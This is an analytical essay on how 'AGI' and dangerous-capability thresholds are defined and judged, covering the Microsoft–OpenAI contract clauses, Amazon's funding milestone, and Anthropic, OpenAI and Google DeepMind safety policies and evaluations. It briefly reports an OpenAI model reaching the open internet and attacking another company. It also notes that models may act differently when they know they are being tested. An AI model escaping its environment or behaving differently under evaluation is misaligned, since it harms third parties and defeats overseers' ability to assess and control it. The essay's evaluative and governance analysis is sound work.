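In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition the year before, in an undisclosed contract. According to the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

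Profits are easier to verify than intelligence because accountants can count them. However, the reported wording required only the *ability* to generate profits, so unless OpenAI waited until it had earned the money, someone would still have had to judge a forecast.

Profit also depends on much more than a system's abilities. Suppose a model brings in $30 billion a year and costs $25 billion to run. At a profit of $5 billion a year, it would take 20 years to reach $100 billion. If cheaper chips cut the running cost to $10 billion, the same model would earn $20 billion a year and reach $100 billion in five years, with no change in its abilities. A price war would have the opposite effect. A very popular but narrow product might reach $100 billion, while a far more capable system that OpenAI gave away would earn nothing.

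The test makes more sense as protection for investors. OpenAI had capped their returns, though GeekWire reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, thought in 2019 that the cap was too high to be "terribly constraining". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, by which time Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. California Insider adds that the $92 billion target was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until Microsoft received it. Four such increases would bring it to

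$92 billion × 1.2⁴ ≈ $191 billion.

It isn't clear whether the AGI test would have risen with Microsoft's target. If it had, the test would have become harder to pass each year for reasons unrelated to AI. A profit test doesn't measure whether a machine can do most of what people do. It is a decent way to decide when an investment has paid off, and an investor can reasonably want to keep its rights until then.

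### An expert panel

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) published new terms for its agreement with Microsoft, which required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, notes that the panel's decision would lead to major changes in how the companies shared technology and revenue. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first, so a wrong verdict would harm Microsoft less than before.

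The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, but it could do nothing about a late one, because the published terms only let the experts check a claim that OpenAI had already made. OpenAI's financial incentive was mostly to make that claim, since it would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel agreed. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20 per cent, which would be at least $4 billion a year based on GeekWire's figure of $20 billion or more for OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

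The announcement left out who would appoint the experts, how many there would be, how they would vote and what evidence they would consider. These details could easily have decided the outcome. Suppose 40 per cent of qualified experts think a certain system is AGI. The chance that at least three members of a randomly chosen panel of five agree with them is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

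Almost a third of such panels would verify a claim that most experts reject. Anyone allowed to choose the members could make verification much more likely while appointing only honest people. The published terms did not require the members to agree first on what a borderline AGI could do, as Angoff's method would have.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new investors, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They did not repeat the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the contract still used the Charter's wording, the reported profit test or something else.

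### The end of the clause

Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft announced amended terms that do not mention AGI at all.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | The licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
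| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. The phrase strongly supports this conclusion for the payments, but less so for the research methods. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which is better evidence.

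The companies stopped trying to make payments depend on what AI could do and tied them to the end of 2030 instead. They could identify that date without a theory of intelligence, so they no longer had to agree on whether AI had reached a given capability.

The table below applies the six validity questions to the three earlier versions. The first column assumes that OpenAI decided alone, as the press reported.

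| Question | Charter wording (2019) | $100 billion in profits (reported for 2023) | Expert panel (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the construct defined? | Partly: "most" and "work" have several readings | Yes, but as earning power | Not in the published terms |
| Do the tasks cover it? | There is no task list | No: one very profitable product might be enough | There is no task list |
| Do scores track outside outcomes? | The definition concerns real work, but includes no way to measure it | Profit is a real outcome, but weak evidence of broad ability | Unknown: it depends on what evidence the panel used |
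| Are rival explanations excluded? | No | No: prices, chip costs and competitors all affect profit | Only if the panel looked for them |
| Is the cut score justified, with its error stated? | No | No: it is exact, but it comes from investors' entitlements | No: there is no published voting rule or standard of proof |
| Are interests and consequences examined? | No: OpenAI decided and stood to gain | Only investors' interests | Partly: outsiders check OpenAI's claim, and Microsoft keeps its main rights |

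The panel was an improvement on the sixth question, and it might have done well on the others if its members had designed a good test. But under the contract as published, their verdict would have counted even if the test was bad.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing, at which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman then mentioned the contract and described AGI instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In a later interview, he went further, saying he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived."

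A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars, but by September Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Siegler concludes that AGI had become a marketing term. That seems fair for Brockman's use of it, although he may also have been sincere. Huang also had a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI's February funding round.

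The AGI Society pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's game to Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, and noted that none is generally accepted. The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for both Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Results from those older models are weak evidence about Astra.

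Astra's own results are uneven. It scored near-perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Nobody had tested it directly on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed. The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the internal model's Navier–Stokes proof. That distinction might have mattered a great deal under the 2019 contract, which required "a" system.

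None of these percentages measures a share of economically valuable work, so they can't establish whether Astra meets the Charter's definition. Epoch AI's trials are more relevant. Even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the employee standard on every task in those trials. One research group's work is a tiny part of the economy, but the result makes it hard to believe that Astra already outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

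Researchers who judged the claim by other definitions reached other answers. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things, even if badly. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark. An employer applying the Charter might count that speed as outperforming him.

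### Who writes, certifies and revises a definition?

These disagreements mattered more to Microsoft because it did not know whose answer counted. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones published a proposed framework for examining that question alongside a definition's content. It combines a score on five criteria for settling disputes with questions about who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise it.

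The second part of the framework exposes a problem with the Microsoft contract that better wording would not have fixed. OpenAI wrote the original definition and, at first, could certify that its own system met it. The 2025 panel added outside verification, but the two companies could still revise the terms in private. OpenAI's stated mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, yet the public couldn't read the 2019 definition until a lawsuit revealed it.

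Aguilera Briones also tried the framework on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, human mental abilities or speed of learning did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not directly apply to Astra.

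Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and accepts that the framework isn't validated until other people apply it. Two people might score the same definition differently. The questions about authorship and certification are useful even without the scores, since a government could ask them of any company whose definition it planned to adopt.

### Amazon's hidden milestone

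At least one other large deal may still depend on AGI. In February 2026, while the terms were under negotiation, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing.

Amazon's regulatory filings confirm part of this. According to GeekWire, Amazon may invest the $35 billion whenever it likes, but a stock market listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige it to. After a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon has five business days to buy the remaining shares. The definition of that event is blacked out in the public version of the filing.

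Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," but this doesn't settle whether the milestone that triggers Amazon's payment is AGI. GeekWire takes the remark as a sign that it isn't. However, Altman was describing deals that stop at AGI, as Microsoft's rights would have, whereas Amazon's payment would start at the milestone. The milestone could just as well be a revenue target or something else.

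If the condition is AGI, OpenAI stands to gain $35 billion by reaching it, and the deal needs a sound definition and an independent judge at least as much as the Microsoft deal did. The commitment expires on 31 December 2028.

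## Can the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies meet the standard?

Microsoft and OpenAI could replace AGI with a date because their clause only decided who got paid. A safety policy can't use a date, because the safeguards have to be ready whenever a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that describes dangerous capabilities and what the company will do once a model has them. Each company decides for itself whether its model has reached a threshold.

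None of the three policies uses AGI as a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, mentions AGI in a sentence about the company's mission, but its risk tiers cover cyber attacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The policies' closest threshold to general capability is the ability to do AI research.

### How the companies define their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two capability levels. OpenAI won't deploy a model at the "High" level until the risks have been sufficiently reduced, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.0, the source of the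 table's definitions, describes the thresholds as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to cause severe harm.

| Company | AI that does AI research | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, or AI progress runs at "double the rate" and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason | Can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon capable of catastrophe |
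| OpenAI | Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Google DeepMind | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost, or has substantially accelerated AI progress | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |

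Anthropic's "double the rate" is more demanding than it sounds, because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller gain. Anthropic's wording could have meant doubling either progress or productivity until Anthropic (2026) clarified it in April.

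OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. A company that had tripled its pace could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI also has a lower threshold for AI research, at its High level. Neither company has shown why the danger starts at the multiple it chose.

### From test scores to a verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, shows how a company gets from results to a decision. Of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 (the one in the table) concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns new ones. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

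For CB-1, Anthropic used three kinds of automated test and stated in advance what it would consider a notable result:

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on planning how to obtain a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the average for human experts | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past the screening done by companies that make it | Meets all five criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | Met all five for 1 pathogen |

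A model that refuses to answer a question scores lower even if it is able to answer. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards, though that version also sometimes refused.

The first result is only 0.01 above the mark, which could easily be noise, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the card why the mark is 0.80. The virology test has a better standard because it compares the model with people, but recent models score so far above the experts that the comparison no longer helps with decisions. Anthropic had also just updated the test. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version and lost by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic considered such differences meaningless, which seems right.

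Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test. The test's automatic grader can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not produce a functioning virus, so the score is a poor guide to whether the DNA would be dangerous. This is a failure of construct validity, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the flaw alongside a result that made the model look safer.

Anthropic concluded that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1, and treated the model as if it had. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful score, and it means the exact cut score hardly matters. The safeguards were already in place for earlier models, and keeping them unnecessarily does far less harm than removing them from a model that needs them.

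### Experts instead of a cut score

CB-2 was harder to judge, and Anthropic relied mostly on experts. They tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

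Another exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise.

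That is close to what CB-2 describes, but an exercise with five teams is too small to establish a gap between specialists and generalists or to rule one out. Even if the two specialist teams had come first and second, luck alone would produce that ranking one time in ten.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, because the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still applied the stricter biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5. The decision on CB-2 may well be right, but Anthropic stated no result that would have forced it to decide otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the same complaint about the next model. He agrees that it falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

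### What happened when the research tests ran out

When tests stop working, assessments can become more subjective, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its Risk Report that month, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, drew on a survey of how staff used the model.

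METR's (2026) review of that report found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

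By August, models were scoring too close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based research tests for the scores to distinguish them, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk "low", though with less confidence.

That made the pace of progress more important as evidence. Anthropic announced in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its risk report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the report's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in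 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the research threshold. Its reasons were that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones, and that the company saw no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reached the same conclusion.

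The second reason is not quite the rule in the policy. The policy asks whether progress as a whole has doubled, or will, and whether AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of that. An "AI-attributable 2×" could mean that AI must account for a doubling by itself. Suppose AI causes 80 per cent of the speed-up. For AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to be

1 + 1/0.8 = 2.25

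times as fast as before. The phrase may only be shorthand, but with estimates this close to two, the difference could change the verdict.

### Is 1.9 close enough to two?

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

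If we treat 1.9 as the middle of METR's uncertainty and assume a distribution that fits its interval, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable. Since a result below the threshold allows a company to do less, a cautious examiner would require a clearer gap between the estimate and the threshold.

The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so faster gains on them may not mean equally fast gains in open-ended work.

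Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared in November that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold. METR's summary for that model only partly supports him. One way to cross is to be able to fully automate AI research, which METR (2026) thought unlikely for this model. The other is to double the rate of progress, and the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Progress is already close to double the old rate, so Anthropic needs to explain why it doesn't expect a doubling.

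### Google DeepMind's own measurement

Google DeepMind reached a different result in October 2026 with similar evidence. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

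Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that at Anthropic, too, AI wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products and systems, in this case Claude. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast research is going, because researchers still have to choose each experiment, wait for it to run and interpret the results. If writing code takes 30 per cent of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project goes only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7).

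The pace of progress is a much better outcome to measure because the thresholds are about that pace. But the two companies use different indexes, so their results aren't directly comparable, and Google DeepMind's managers don't all describe its progress the same way. The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have been describing a later period or weighing the evidence differently.

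### Why it is harder to show that a model is below a threshold

One clear success can show that a model is able to do something. A failure shows much less, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or another attempt. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 60 times in a row. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which is still 5 per cent when

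p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

So the tests can't confidently rule out a success rate of nearly 5 per cent. At that rate, a criminal who made 60 attempts with the model would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The two conclusions also need tests of different difficulty. Evaluators can show that a model is above a threshold if it completes a task at least as hard as the threshold. To show that a model is below, they need an easier task that any model above the threshold could do, and the model has to fail it despite every reasonable effort to help. Once models pass all the easier tasks, those tests no longer provide evidence that the models are safe, but nobody has yet shown that the models are dangerous. Scores can also be weaker evidence when a model knows it is being tested, since it may behave differently in ordinary use.

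In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

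OpenAI has applied the same reasoning to cyber attacks. After testing a model more advanced than GPT-5.6 Sol, it announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Requiring a company to rule out a dangerous capability is a good rule because it leaves the burden of proof with the company. But outsiders need to know what evidence would stop the company from ruling the capability out. After an OpenAI model got onto the open internet and attacked another company, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident wasn't Critical, OpenAI had to explain much more about "how this threshold works" (Fortune, 2026).

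### The six validity questions

| Question | AI research thresholds | Biological weapons thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Is the construct defined? | Anthropic: yes, in detail. OpenAI and Google DeepMind: partly, since "superhuman" and "substantially" are vague | All three: in outline, but how much help counts is a matter of degree |
| Do the tasks cover it? | No policy fixes a list of tasks, and Anthropic's best tests have saturated | No policy fixes a list. Anthropic's tests cover knowledge, planning and design, but not making a weapon |
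| Do scores track outside outcomes? | Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure their own pace of progress. OpenAI's speed criterion would require the same | No, for all three: nobody can let novices try to make a real weapon |
| Are rival explanations excluded? | Anthropic: partly, since AI's share of the speed-up is a guess. Google DeepMind: it considered computing power. OpenAI: its policy leaves this to the company's assessment | Anthropic: partly, by testing a version that refuses less. OpenAI and Google DeepMind: their policies leave this to the company's assessment |
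| Is the cut score justified, with its error stated? | No, for all three: neither the required speed-up nor the acceptable doubt has a stated basis | Anthropic: no, 0.80 comes without a reason. OpenAI and Google DeepMind: their policies set no score |
| Are interests and consequences examined? | Consequences are, but each company decides about its own model. Anthropic let METR review its evidence | Consequences are, but each company decides. Outsiders tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI |

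The thresholds do best on the first question, and better than the phrase "most economically valuable work" did in the Microsoft contract. They also connect each capability to a particular danger, so people can argue about whether a test is relevant.

The policies are weakest on the last question. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, AI self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluator, while the biology tests involved both the testing group SecureBio and a US government centre.

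### A threshold that anyone can count

Laws in the EU and California avoid these arguments by starting with the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

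A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and two people who count honestly should get nearly the same answer. The count doesn't require a panel of subject experts, such as virologists. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed the Turing test in San Diego. That total is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

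The weakness is that the number measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

in three years. It would then fall below both lines with no loss of ability. Developers can also improve a model without any more training. A change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by about 36 points, with the same training compute.

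Computing power is still a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, though it would be a bad way to decide whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The EU uses it roughly for the first purpose, since a developer can argue that its model is an exception and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

### Why the companies want room for judgement

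Anthropic doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, mainly because, it says, AI is changing too fast. Its own history supports this. An early version of its policy named placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. Anthropic later used what it considered a better test, then acknowledged in 2024 that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. If Anthropic had written the DNA test into its current policy, the policy would now require a test the company doesn't trust.

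Anthropic also worries about competition. It no longer promises to meet its full recommendations for the industry regardless of what others do, because if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. This is a reason to be flexible about safeguards, but not about whether a model has reached a threshold, which doesn't depend on what competitors do.

The argument about changing tests is good, but it only covers the choice of tests. A company could leave that choice open and still commit to a level of confidence, publish in advance what test result would change its mind, and let someone else make the final decision. Anthropic accepts part of this. It admits that companies may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably to have third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

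### What an outside auditor could check

Outside audits of AI companies may soon become normal in the United States. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check.

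METR's work at Anthropic suggests what an auditor could do well. It found a miscounted survey answer and compared the public version of a report with the private one. It took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, and it published a conclusion less favourable than the company's. But Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern, but readers have to trust METR on much of the result.

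Anthropic's policy also doesn't require outside review where it matters most, which is when the company wrongly decides that a model is below the AI research threshold. A full external review is compulsory only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request a review anyway, and Anthropic invited METR to do a review without being required to. A stronger rule would make review compulsory whenever a model comes close to the threshold, and let the reviewer decide what counts as close.

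## Should one AGI threshold give way to several, each built for a purpose?

AI companies' safety policies set separate thresholds for weapons, cyber attacks and AI research, and none of these thresholds requires AGI to have arrived. Many forecasters and investors still ask about a single moment when AGI arrives. Some critics think the question isn't worth asking because nobody would recognise the moment and little would follow from it.

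### Would anyone notice?

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the bomb had worked, and it soon changed world politics, but they expect neither to be true of AGI. Electricity and computers took decades to transform the economy because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and a more capable AI system would face similar delays.

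They also argue that OpenAI's Charter definition, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than a system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, so no laboratory test could settle it. We could check only after AI had spread far enough through the economy, which would be too late to help with planning.

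In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. That was true of OpenAI's "AGI era" declaration in September 2026, but only because the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft was gone by then. How much a declaration matters depends on the contracts and laws tied to it.

The argument from slow adoption is much weaker for dangerous abilities, since a model that can help make a biological weapon needs only one user to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ability isn't the same as power, and that people choose how much power to give a system. But people can choose badly, as OpenAI did when one of its models reached the open internet and attacked another company.

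They do want early warnings of AI that improves itself, but their best point is that warnings tied to AGI might come at the wrong time. A system could meet a definition of AGI without being close to improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition. Yoshua Bengio has a similar worry, although he co-wrote "A Definition of AGI". According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he thinks AI's abilities are so uneven that AGI may not be the next big breakthrough, and that dangerous capabilities may already exist.

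### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a goal for a whole field. They think the term gives a false impression of agreement, encourages bad science and hides political choices behind technical language. In their view, it also lets researchers put off hard decisions by calling a tool "general". They list eight things "general" can mean in machine learning, including handling many tasks, being trainable for any task and accepting many kinds of data. A developer who promises more generality may not have decided which of these is worth having. They recommend that the field adopt specific goals, and more of them, chosen by a wider range of people.

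Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples of people misusing the term "AGI", but they don't compare research on AGI with research that never mentions it. Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks found that narrower terms are often contested too, so dropping "AGI" would leave researchers with the same trouble over "reasoning". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a better account of AGI might avoid some of their objections, and they credit DeepMind's levels with partly doing so. They still reject AGI as a goal, largely because the word now carries so much hype. The word does seem overhyped, but that is a stronger reason for companies to stop advertising with it than for researchers to stop studying general ability.

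### Do laws, contracts and forecasts need one event?

Laws, contracts and forecasts do need clear events, as defenders of a single threshold can argue, but AGI has not been one. Microsoft and OpenAI ended up using dates instead, and natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI* quotes Sam Altman calling AGI "not a super-useful term". The EU and California use counts of computing operations in their laws. Metaculus's two main AGI forecasts are more than three years apart. For predicting when AI will replace accountants, a question about accountants would be more useful than one about AGI.

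The argument about attention is better, because few voters or politicians would follow a debate about a dozen separate abilities, and a shared term lets them discuss many changes at once. But a word can do this without marking a threshold. Many countries set different ages for driving, voting and standing for office, and people there still find the word "adult" useful. In jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, the writer Jasmine Sun similarly treats AGI as an aspiration more than a technical milestone.

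Using several thresholds has costs too. Suppose a system is below ten thresholds, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing that it is above. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A company can also advertise whichever threshold its model has passed and not mention the others. And a list of thresholds protects people only from the dangers that somebody thought to include. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found no coverage of evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

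I would still choose several thresholds.

### Which claim does the evidence support?

A threshold built for one decision needs evidence about that decision. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) therefore begins with the claim someone wants to make. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that a system can solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and the ability to adapt.

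The kind of evidence needed depends on the distance between the test and the claim:

| What the Olympiad score is supposed to show | What matters most |
|---|---|
| Skill at Olympiad problems | Whether the problems cover the range, and whether the result holds in other settings |
| Skill at textbook algebra | The same, and whether Olympiad scores predict textbook scores |
| Mathematical reasoning | The same checks on coverage and settings, and whether scores agree with other measures of reasoning and differ from measures of, say, memorisation |

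A flawed test can still be useful under this approach. Salaudeen and colleagues apply it to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but it can't establish that the model can reason in general. They also warn that even when the measurement is perfect, a threshold can make a conclusion invalid if it ignores what happens to people who are wrongly classified.

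The approach doesn't say how much evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings subjective. It has still spread beyond academic debate. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* presents it to policymakers, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses it to judge tests of abilities such as situational awareness. That study covers only three of the five kinds of validity, leaving out agreement with an established standard and the effects of using the results. A regulator would want to know about both, although it's hard to say what the established standard for loss of control would be.

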